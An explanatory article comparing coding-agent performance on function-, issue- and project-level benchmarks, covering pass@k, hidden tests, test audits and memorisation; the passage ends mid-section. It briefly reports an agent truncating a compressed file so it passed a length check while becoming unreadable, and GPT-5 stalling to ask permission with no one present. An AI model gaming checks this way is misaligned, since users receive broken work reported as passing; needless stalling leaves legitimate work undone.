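# Why AI coding agents do better on single functions than on whole software projects

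## From a single function to a whole project

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read and edit files, run commands and decide when it is finished. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn how to continue a passage from huge collections of text. Those collections include a lot of program code, so the models also learn to write programs. People now use coding agents for jobs ranging from correcting one line to building an application from scratch. Language models write short, self-contained pieces of code almost without error, but agents that run on the same models often fail to deliver a complete program that does everything in its description.

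A whole program takes more code than a single function, and it also takes more decisions, because someone who asks for a function has already settled most of the questions that someone who asks for a program leaves open.

### How a coding agent runs

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and limits, and carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will process, from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note about the current folder and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model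 again. If the model replies with a message to the user, the loop stops.

Suppose a user wants a function that takes a date as text and returns true if the date exists and false if it doesn't. For "2026-02-29" it should return false, because 2026 is not a leap year. An agent might begin by reading the files already in the folder, then write a short plan (Codex has a separate tool for this) and put a first version of the function in a file. Next it runs the function on a few dates. If the function returns true for 29 February 1900, the agent corrects the leap-year rule, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and runs the function again. Finally, it submits the work by writing that the date check is ready.

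The basic loop does not guarantee that the agent's final message is true. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For a coding agent, the outcome is the code it leaves behind.

Each pass through the loop makes the prompt longer because earlier commands and their output stay in it. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can process in one call, counting input and output together. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, which may fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the long history with a shorter version, and continues from there. It will rarely need to do this for a date check, but may need to do it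 more than once for a large program.

The harness can make a real difference to the result. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early coding agent with a small set of commands for searching a project, viewing a file a hundred lines at a time and editing it. An automatic check rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. With this harness, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 reported software problems, compared with 11% using an ordinary command line. Those scores are out of date, but they show why a score describes a model and harness together, which is also how Anthropic defines what is being evaluated.

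### Function-level tasks and pass@k

A function is a named piece of code that takes some input and returns a result. In a function-level task, the model receives the function's name and inputs (its signature) with a short description, and writes the body. The date check is one example. Its description specifies the form of the input and the two possible answers, and no other code needs to change, so the model only has to find a correct method and write it down.

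The historical standard for such tasks is HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) that Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 Python problems, each with a signature, a description and an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. One of the easier problems is to add 1 to every number in a list. In a much harder one, the model is given a function that scrambles a text by rotating its letters in groups of three, and has to write the function that restores the original. The 2021 model, an earlier system also named Codex, solved the first in about 90% of its attempts and the second in about 0.5%. It wrote each function in one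 go, without tools or a loop, and an attempt counted as solved if the function passed the tests.

Chen and colleagues ran the code because comparing its text with a reference solution is a poor way to judge whether it works. Two correct programs can look quite different, and in the study's data, wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

Since a model picks its tokens partly at random, the same request can produce a correct function once and a faulty one the next time. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One could simply draw k attempts per problem and look, but the result would swing a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of attempts n for each problem (they used 200), counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

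pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only wrong ones, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one right answer. The benchmark score is the average of this second share over all problems.

If three of ten attempts at the date check are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 for k = 1, which is the plain success rate. For k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 of them contain only wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives about 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

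A model's score depends on k, the number of attempts it gets at each problem. The 2021 Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and more than 70% with a hundred. The second figure counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred attempts is correct, but a user would have to pick out the correct one, which in effect means knowing the tests. For a user who wants one finished piece of work, the more relevant measure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

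### Issue-level tasks

An issue is a report on GitHub that a program has a bug or lacks a feature. In an issue-level task, the agent receives an issue and the whole existing codebase, and has to fix the bug or add the feature. The language, files, data formats and outside libraries are already in place. The agent has to work out where the problem lies, which lines to change, and what else depends on them.

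*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made this the next standard after HumanEval. The researchers started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with usable tests. The issues average 195 words, and the codebases average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The programmers' own fixes were usually small, changing an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, so most of the difficulty is in finding the code to change and understanding the code around it.

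Each issue has at least one test that fails before the fix and must pass after it. A median of 51 further tests check for regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before the change but fails after it. The model resolves the issue only if all these tests pass.

One of the issues is a user's report that Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model in the 2023 experiments found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, so its code failed a test that switched the setting off. SWE-bench and its later versions became widely used to evaluate coding agents, although some of their tests turned out to be faulty.

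### Project-level tasks

In a project-level task, the agent starts with an empty workspace and a specification, a document describing what the software must do. It must produce a complete, running program, usually with several files. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks of different sizes from the same 58 open-source projects. The functions average 29 lines and the complete projects 2,464, about 85 times as many. Tasks of intermediate size include writing a single missing file, or filling in the working code for a project when given a skeleton of folders, file names and interfaces.

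To see what the extra lines involve, imagine a small messaging service. People can open an account with a name and a password, log in, and send messages to other account holders. They can search the messages they have sent or received by word and by date range. They can also delete their account, in which case every message they sent must disappear, including from the recipients' inboxes. Each of these behaviours is a requirement. The earlier date check could be one small part of this program, since the search has to reject a range that begins on 31 April.

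The half-page specification leaves many decisions to the agent. It has to choose a programming language and decide whether to put everything in one file or use separate files for accounts, messages and search. It has to choose dependencies, the outside libraries that handle web requests or store passwords safely, and list them so that the program installs on other computers. It has to provide a command that builds or starts the service. It also has to decide what happens when someone enters a wrong password or writes to an account that does not exist.

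The parts of a project must also use the same data formats. A stored message needs a sender, and the agent can record the sender's name or an internal number. It can store the time as text or as a count of seconds. Any of these choices may be fine, but the code that saves messages and the code that searches them have to follow the same ones. How the sender is recorded also affects account deletion. If messages carry only names, and a new user later takes the name of someone who left, the program must not give that user the old messages.

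Account deletion is the clearest example of a rule that affects several files. The account code has to remove the account and end any open logins. The message code has to delete the user's messages, and if the search keeps its own index of words, they have to be removed from that too. The specification states the rule in one sentence, but unlike the date check, it can't be implemented in a single function unless other parts of the program provide the operations that function needs.

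*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same questions that a human programmer faces before writing any code: which language and build system to use, how to organise the code, which data structures to choose and how to handle errors. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 projects from university programming courses, for which the human solutions average about ten source files. It also stresses that the agent must organise the files and configure the build by itself.

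Some project-level benchmarks leave less of this to the agent. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the agent rebuilds 104 Python libraries, each from a single document that averages nearly 19,000 tokens. The document lists the required outside packages, gives the expected folder structure and describes the functions and classes that the tests will call. In *ProgramBench*, the agent gets the user documentation and a finished program that it can run but not read, and may write its own version in any language. Some *ProjDevBench* tasks start with a partial codebase that the agent has to complete. The freest of these settings tests design as well as coding, while in *NL2Repo-Bench* the agent is given part of the design.

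### Hidden tests and full resolution

In all these benchmarks the score depends mainly on hidden tests, automatic checks that the agent never sees. If the agent could read them, it could write code that satisfies those particular checks and little else. For the messaging service, a hidden test might create two accounts, send a message from the first to the second, delete the first account, and confirm that the second user's search no longer finds the message. Such a test checks the service's behaviour, so it does not depend on how the agent arranged its files. The agent should also write its own tests, but they do not count towards the score. In *ProjDevBench* the agent may submit between 2 and 18 times, depending on the problem, and an automatic judge returns verdicts such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded".

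Suppose the service has 40 hidden tests and the agent's version passes 38. Its partial test score, the share of tests passed, is 95%, but it fails on full resolution, which requires passing every hidden test of a task. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used a collection of programming-contest problems whose creators had reported both measures, the partial score only because so few solutions were fully correct. Chen and colleagues ignored the partial score. In *ProgramBench*, Yang and colleagues report it but warn that it is meaningful only for comparing models.

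Full resolution is also a much stricter standard for a project than for a function because there is more to get right. A HumanEval problem has 7.7 tests on average, while the median *ProgramBench* task has 770.

The project-level benchmarks calculate their main scores differently, so those scores can't be compared directly. *ProgramBench* mainly reports the share of tasks fully resolved. *NL2Repo-Bench* mainly reports the average share of tests passed, and separately counts the libraries that passed every test in a single run. Lu and colleagues weight tests differently and add a code review, which makes up a fifth of the final score. An agent that passed exactly half of the tests in every project would score 50% on the main measure in *NL2Repo-Bench* and zero on the one in *ProgramBench*.

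## Scores on single functions and on whole projects

HumanEval no longer separates the best language models, because models from 2024 already solved about nine in ten of its problems. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran it on five models in *E2EDev*. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, solved 146 of the 164 problems with one attempt each (89.0%), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max solved 147. Even Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a good laptop, solved 134 (81.7%). A newer model can beat GPT-4o by at most the 18 remaining problems, or 11 percentage points. On a different set of 164 similar problems, a score near 90% would typically move by two or three points by chance, far more than the one-problem difference between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Max.

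The 89% is probably slightly too high. Liu and colleagues also used HumanEval-ET, which has the same functions but more tests for each, and GPT-4o's score fell to 80.5%. This suggests that about 14 of the functions it wrote contained a mistake that the original tests did not catch.

HumanEval problems are also unusually self-contained. A function in a real project usually has to call other functions, accept the project's own data types and follow its conventions. PolyCodeEval, from October 2026, includes 2,324 functions of this kind in five programming languages. Yang and colleagues removed the body of each function, gave the model the signature and a description, then put the new body into the original project and ran the tests that involve it. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, got only 48.8% of the functions fully right from a single prompt. For more than a third of the functions, the project failed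 to build, meaning its source code could no longer be turned into a program that runs.

The best result, 71.7% of the functions correct, came from combining GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder, a 2023 method that searches the project for related code, drafts the function, and uses the draft to search again. Many of the single-prompt failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor coding, since the model could not see the names and types it needed. Scores of about 90% come from self-contained exercises, and functions inside a larger program are considerably harder.

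### The same models on functions and on web applications

To see how much harder a whole program is, Liu and colleagues gave both kinds of task to the five models with HumanEval scores, changing as little else as possible. For whole programs they used their own benchmark, E2EDev, which consists of 46 small web applications, such as calculators, forms and games, modelled on popular public projects on GitHub. Agents running on GPT-4o read each project's code and drafted a list of requirements, which people checked and corrected. The benchmark has 244 requirements and 703 tests.

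One of the applications is a piano that users can play on the screen. One requirement is that clicking a key must play the matching sound file and highlight the key for 150 milliseconds. The test opens the page in a browser, clicks the key, and checks that the highlight appears and then disappears. In the published example, the step that should check the sound does nothing, so a silent piano would also pass. The main score is the share of requirements met. Each requirement has about three tests and counts as met only if all of them pass.

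Liu and colleagues tried six methods of generating the code. The simplest sends the model the whole specification in a single prompt. GPT-Engineer also uses one model, but has it analyze the requirements before writing the project. The other four divide the work among several copies of the model, which are assigned roles such as analyst, coder and tester.

With a single prompt, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of HumanEval but met only 46.0% of the requirements for the web applications in E2EDev. Qwen2.5-Max scored 89.6% and 43.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.7% and 22.4%. The method made less difference than the kind of task. GPT-4o scored 91.5% and 50.8% with GPT-Engineer, and 90.9% and 42.7% with ChatDev, in which copies of the model discuss the work in a series of chats. The gap between the two Qwen models widened from 8 points on HumanEval to 21 points on E2EDev.

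MetaGPT did much worse than the other methods. It has a "product manager" rewrite the user's request, an "architect" plan the files and an "engineer" write the code. With GPT-4o it solved 45.7% of HumanEval, about half of what the same model solved from a single prompt. Liu and colleagues found that MetaGPT often changed the required function's name or inputs during planning, so the tests could not call the function even if its logic was right. Nearly 30% of the outputs had the wrong name.

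On the web applications, MetaGPT with GPT-4o met none of the requirements. The tests find buttons and other elements by identifiers that each E2EDev specification prescribes, so there are many more names to get wrong. But renaming can explain at most part of the failure, because MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Max solved 82.3% of HumanEval and still met only 1.7% of the requirements. Many of its projects had missing files or syntax errors. A low project score can therefore come from the software around the model as well as from the model itself.

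These models' success on HumanEval did not carry over to small web applications with any of the methods. The size of the drop cannot be calculated from the paired scores, because HumanEval uses Python and measures the share of functions solved, while the applications need HTML, CSS and JavaScript and are scored by the share of requirements met.

Memorisation probably also raised the HumanEval scores. The problems and many solutions had been public since 2021, well before the five models were trained. The projects behind E2EDev are also public, but Liu and colleagues wrote new requirements and added their own identifiers, so a model that had memorised the original code would still have had to adapt it. The study did not measure how much memorisation contributed to either set of scores.

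The models with both scores date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 from late 2025, has no HumanEval score. It met 53.8% of the E2EDev requirements with GPT-Engineer, the best result in the study, and 48.7% from a single prompt. Liu and colleagues also ran it in two real coding agents, where it did worse, meeting 43.5% with OpenHands and 44.7% with SWE-agent. They attribute the lower scores to a mismatch with the task, since SWE-agent was made for existing codebases and OpenHands for work with regular feedback from a user. The lower scores are still a reason to be cautious about applying the study to the agents people use now.

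### Functions, files and projects from the same code

PolyCodeEval allows a closer comparison because its functions, files and complete projects all come from the same 58 programs. In the file-level tasks, the agent fills in one file, on average 898 lines long, in an otherwise complete project. Codex with GPT-5.4 passed every relevant test on 76.7% of the 150 files. It fully succeeded on 20.7% of the whole projects, which it had to write from an empty workspace. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 56.7% on files and 22.4% on whole projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

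The two agents differ by only one project on whole projects, 13 against 12. On files, 20 of Claude Code's 150 runs crashed or exceeded a ten-minute limit and left nothing to grade, which lowered its score.

No method in the study covers all three sizes. The agents worked on files and projects, and the single-prompt method was used for functions and files. With a single prompt, GPT-5.4 got 48.8% of the functions right and 55.3% of the files, although the files are about 30 times as long. A model that writes a file sees the file's outline and descriptions of all its functions. To test whether this helps, Yang and colleagues took individual functions out of the generated files and compared them with the same functions written separately. GPT-5.4 got 55.0% right when it wrote the whole file and 50.1% when it wrote the functions separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 51.6% and 40.2%.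 A longer task is not always harder if the model also gets more information about the surrounding code.

The sharp drop in scores comes between single files and whole projects. An agent starting from nothing has to write all the parts that already work when it only fills in a file. Of the projects written from nothing, 26% of Claude Code's and 36% of Codex's did not build. Projects that built passed about 90% of their tests on average, but only about a fifth of all projects passed every test.

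Giving the agents the folders, file names and interfaces in advance raised full resolution to 31.0% for Claude Code and 29.3% for Codex, but most of the difference between files and projects remained. Fewer of Claude Code's projects built (62.1%, down from 74.1%), apparently because the new code had to fit a fixed structure.

The tasks used the same programs but differed in more than size. For functions and files, Yang and colleagues ran only the tests that involve the missing code. For projects, they ran a full set of tests through the program's public interfaces, so there was more to pass. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the specifications from the original code, and a summary of a whole project may leave out details that a description of one function would include. The programs are also public, and Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule out memorisation.

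### Benchmarks for complete projects

Several other benchmarks test only project-level work. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, from December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code had the best average, passing 40.2% of the hidden tests for the benchmark's 104 Python libraries. The same model scored 39.9% and 39.2% in two other harnesses, so the choice of harness made little difference here. No model passed every test for more than five libraries in a single run.

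The researchers also repeated the experiment with the tests visible to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed 59.4% of the tests and completed 18 of the 104 libraries, up from three. Some of the original failures must therefore have come from details that the agent did not infer from the document. But even when it could see the tests, the agent failed at least one in each of the other 86 libraries.

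ProjDevBench, a February 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues, reports that 27.38% of submissions passed (484 out of 1,768). This acceptance rate is not the share of projects solved, because every failed attempt at a project lowers it. Codex with GPT-5 had the best overall score, which includes credit for partial success, at 77.9 out of 100.

That average includes 15 tasks for which the agent received part of the code. On the five that started from scratch, Codex with GPT-5 scored 72.0, and the best result was 73.2, for Gemini 3 Pro in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

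The specifications in *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what a user without technical knowledge might write. They describe web applications in everyday language, for instance one for finding and reserving a parking space. The agent has up to five hours and can use test versions of payment and email services. A second agent then opens the finished application in a browser and follows prepared workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. In the March 2026 paper, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded, and an application's score was the share of its workflows that passed.

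The best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 61.8% on the 50 test applications. Only 8.8% of the applications from the five best models passed every workflow, and 12.8% failed all of them. Models that are about equally good at repairing existing software may differ widely at creating it. Tran and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were only 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench, the set of issue-level tasks, but 42.7 points apart on whole applications.

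Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) with 83.5%, using OpenHands, the same harness as in the March experiments. Under grading rules introduced in November, a workflow passes only if every step succeeds, and a second model checks each failure against screenshots and other evidence before it counts. When Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, regraded existing applications under these rules, all the scores fell, so the rise of almost 22 points since March probably understates the progress. Still, no model consistently produces applications that pass every test.

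*From Assistant to Independent Developer* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents AppForge, a set of 101 tasks based on real Android apps. An Android app has to keep its data consistent while the operating system pauses and resumes it and while several operations run at once, which a single function rarely has to do. According to the first version of the paper, *AppForge* (2025), the model receives a description of the app's features, including identifiers that the code must use, and returns the name and contents of each file. GPT-5, the best of 12 models, produced a functionally correct app for 19 of the 101 tasks (18.8%).

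The table lists the best result on each benchmark. For PolyCodeEval it gives only the projects written from an empty workspace.

| Benchmark | Tasks and input | What the score counts | Best result | System and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2EDev, Liu and colleagues | 46 web applications, from detailed requirements | Requirements with all tests passed | 53.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-Engineer, 2025 |
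| *NL2Repo-Bench* | 104 Python libraries, from long technical documents | Average share of tests passed | 40.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, December 2025 |
| ProjDevBench, Lu and colleagues | 20 course projects, most with partial code | Weighted tests (80%) and code review (20%) | 77.9 out of 100 | GPT-5 in Codex, February 2026 |
| Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues | 50 web applications, from short everyday descriptions | Workflows with at least 90% of steps passed | 61.8% | GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenHands, March 2026 |
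| Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1, Vals AI | As above | Workflows with every step passed | 83.5% | Claude Fable 5.2 in OpenHands, December 2026 |
| AppForge, Ran and colleagues | 101 Android apps, from feature descriptions | Functionally correct apps | 18.8% | GPT-5, ICLR 2026 (first version October 2025) |
| PolyCodeEval, Yang and colleagues | 58 projects in five languages, from specifications | Projects with every test passed | 22.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, October 2026 |

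Most of these figures, even those from PolyCodeEval, the most recent study, are for models that newer ones have overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on whole projects in that study, scored 51.5% on Vibe Code Bench in March, 32 points below the leader in December (and under the more lenient rule). Current agents would very likely complete more than 22.4% of the PolyCodeEval projects, though we cannot work out how many more from a result on one benchmark.

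### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

The gap between a HumanEval score of about 90% and the project results in the table depends heavily on what each project score counts. GPT-4o scored 89.0% on HumanEval. In E2EDev, the applications it wrote from a single prompt met 46.0% of the requirements, and the same applications passed 60.9% of the tests. The gap is therefore 43 points when measured by requirements and 28 when measured by tests.

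Comparing scores from different project-level benchmarks is no more reliable. GPT-5 came first in both ProjDevBench, with 77.9 points, and AppForge, with 18.8%. In NL2Repo-Bench it scored 21.7% and ranked ninth among 12 combinations of model and harness, in large part because it tended to stop and ask whether it should continue when nobody was there to answer. The three benchmarks differ in their programs, harnesses and scoring.

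Two benchmarks with similar tasks and a similarly strict rule can give different results. In *ViBench*, which also uses automated browser tests, Claude Opus 4.6 built 46% of the applications fully correctly at the first attempt. In the March experiments on Vibe Code Bench, only 8.8% of the applications built by the five best models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were perfect.

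## How much of the gap comes from faulty tests

An agent can fail a project without making a mistake. Suppose the specification for the messaging service leaves the order of search results open, and a hidden test expects the newest message first. An agent that lists the oldest first has built a reasonable service but fails the task, however good the rest of its code is.

A project has many requirements, and one mismatch between the specification and the tests is enough to prevent an agent from fully resolving the task. Low scores on whole projects might therefore reflect poor benchmarks more than poor agents. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *E2E-SWE*, and they built a benchmark of the same name at Meta to address it. They call a task solvable if an agent can work out every tested behaviour from the specification and any program that meets the specification will pass,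 whatever its internal design.

### Audits of issue-level benchmarks

Most of the evidence about faulty tests comes from issue-level tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines part of a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that expert programmers had screened for fairness in 2024. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found material faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

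In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task was to make the program Pylint show the types of variables in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't include. For example, one task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The task described only one of them but kept the tests for all three.

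The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks outside the audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

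Ding and colleagues, who developed the newer issue-level benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed 789 individual runs on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that the tests had rejected a reasonable solution in 24.0% of them.

A faulty test lowers an agent's score only if the agent's code is otherwise correct. To estimate how often this happens, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests in SWE-bench Verified that require details the issue doesn't specify. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

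Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests, and reran 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% now passed. If all the solutions that now passed were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain 7 to 12 percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller, since looser tests also let some wrong code through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions also passed.

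Overly strict tests lower scores on issue-level tasks too, so they can explain why project scores are lower only if they reduce project scores by more.

Recent models also pass many of the faulty tests. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists a score of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 5, which leaves 20 failed tasks. The model must have passed at least 62 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI found faults. The missing details may have come from guesses, the surrounding code, or training data. OpenAI found signs of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

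### Tests that accept wrong code

Weak tests have the opposite effect and inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. That 16.6-point drop is larger than the most that any of the 30 entries could gain in Aggarwal and Hu's experiment.

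In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on newer benchmarks. They examined 4,487 successful runs on five benchmarks, three of which had been designed to avoid weak tests. For each run, an AI agent looked for requirements that the code might violate and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task description called for the behaviour it checked. The code failed at least one such test in 34.4% of the runs, and counting those runs as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

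In one of these runs, the official test checked only that a compressed file was shorter than another one. The agent's code cut off the end of the file to make it short enough, which left it unreadable.

### Whole projects with checked tests

E2E-SWE, released in October 2026, has 186 project-level tasks in 11 programming languages, including 103 in Python. Each is based on a public GitHub project, such as a parser, a database tool or a networking library. The median original project has 7,360 lines of code in 46 files. The agent receives a specification, typically about 17,000 characters, and an empty workspace without internet access. It must write the project and a script that installs it. The grading software copies the result into a fresh environment, runs the script and then applies hidden tests, with a median of 38 per task. A task counts as solved only if the project passes all of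 its tests.

Several earlier benchmarks, including NL2Repo-Bench, use the original projects' tests. Programmers wrote those tests to maintain one codebase, so the tests may call internal functions that a correct new version lacks. For E2E-SWE, software engineers worked with a language model to write new tests that use only the public interface and check only observable behaviour.

The engineers wrote the specification after the tests. Every tested behaviour had to appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention, and every behaviour in the specification had to have a test. If a test depended on something the specification left open, such as the order of search results, they either specified it or changed the test to accept any reasonable answer.

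Language models then reviewed each task. One reviewer compared the tests with the original project, without seeing the specification, to find missing or trivial checks. Another compared the tests with the specification, without seeing the original project, to find tested requirements that the specification didn't state. Next, coding agents attempted the task, and a reviewer examined every failed test to decide whether the agent or the task caused the failure. Another agent repaired the faulty tasks, and the process ran for several rounds.

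Ding and colleagues tested 13 models in the same simple harness, with four attempts per task and up to four hours for each. They also ran the models once on NL2Repo-Bench, using the same harness and settings. The table gives the percentage of projects that passed every test.

| Model | Reasoning effort | E2E-SWE (186 projects) | NL2Repo-Bench (104 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | 67.7% | 22.1% |
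| Claude Fable 5 | high | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | xhigh | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | max | 51.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 46.1% | 12.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | max | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | xhigh | 43.1% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | high | 42.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 36.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 22.6% | 8.7% |
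| GLM-5.2 | high | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | high | 11.7% | 8.7% |

The 13 models don't include Claude Fable 5.2, which led Vibe Code Bench in December, so the top score is probably out of date. Fable 5 might also have done better with more reasoning. Ding and colleagues ran it at the "high" reasoning level because at the next level up its responses often exceeded the length limit.

### Why the same models fail on NL2Repo-Bench

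On NL2Repo-Bench, all but two of the models completed between 8 and 15 of the 104 libraries. GPT-5.6 Sol solved five times as many E2E-SWE tasks as Gemini 3.6 Flash, but completed 8 NL2Repo-Bench libraries to Flash's 9. Project size doesn't explain this. The median original library in NL2Repo-Bench has between 1,500 and 4,000 lines, well below the E2E-SWE median, and most models also wrote less code on NL2Repo-Bench.

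Ding and colleagues suggest that unstated requirements and overly strict tests make many of the libraries effectively unsolvable. They did not audit the tasks to confirm this, but other evidence is consistent with it. *NL2Repo-Bench* itself reports that mismatches with the tests, such as in a function's inputs or a class's attributes, are a common cause of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed more of the libraries when it could see the tests.

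Faulty tests may not explain the whole gap. Before NL2Repo-Bench was released, a senior engineer reviewed the failed tests from trial runs and corrected unclear documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed most of the libraries even when it could see the tests, so that model had other problems.

Newer models pass many more of the individual tests. *From Repositories to Training Environments* gives average partial test scores of 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with a best result of 40.2% in December 2025. This combination of high partial scores and low full resolution could come from a few unfair tests in each library or from a few fair but difficult ones. Without an audit, we can't tell how many failures each kind causes.

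### The faults that remain in E2E-SWE

Ding and colleagues did such an audit for E2E-SWE after the repairs. They took one run of all 186 tasks from each of four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3), 744 attempts in total. For every failed test, Claude Opus 5, as the judge, examined the specification, the test, the error message and the agent's code, and attributed the failure to either the agent or the task.

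In 29 attempts (3.9% of the total), the judge attributed at least one failed test to a fault in the task. Ignoring those tests would make 16 of the 29 attempts (2.2% of the total) pass. The other 13 would still fail because of the agents' own mistakes. The four models failed about half of their attempts, so task faults account for only about 4% of the failures.

The judge may overcount or undercount faulty tasks. Ding and colleagues point out that it may miss a requirement that follows from several parts of the specification together, and so attribute an agent's mistake to the task. But the same kind of review had already guided the repairs, and it will probably miss the same types of fault again. The audit also covered only failed runs. Yao and colleagues found many violations in runs that had passed, and 38 tests for a project of several thousand lines may well leave some behaviour unchecked.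 The true share of correct projects could therefore be lower than the scores in the table.

An experiment that varied reasoning effort gives further evidence that many failures are the models' own. Most current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a setting controls how much they write. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher at each step from "low" to "xhigh". More reasoning would not help much with a task whose requirements are missing. At "max", Opus 4.8 used considerably more tokens than at "xhigh" but did not solve more tasks.

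More work did not by itself lead to better results. Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 220 turns per project and solved 22.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 68 turns and solved 61.2%. The agents generally wrote much less code than the original projects contain, and code length was not strongly related to success.

### Memorised code

The originals are public, so a model may have seen their code during training. To measure copying, Ding and colleagues divided the agent's code and the original into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculated

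containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the collection of sequences in the agent's generated code, and R₁₂ is the collection in the original, or reference, code. A containment of 50% means that half of the sequences in the generated code also occur in the original.

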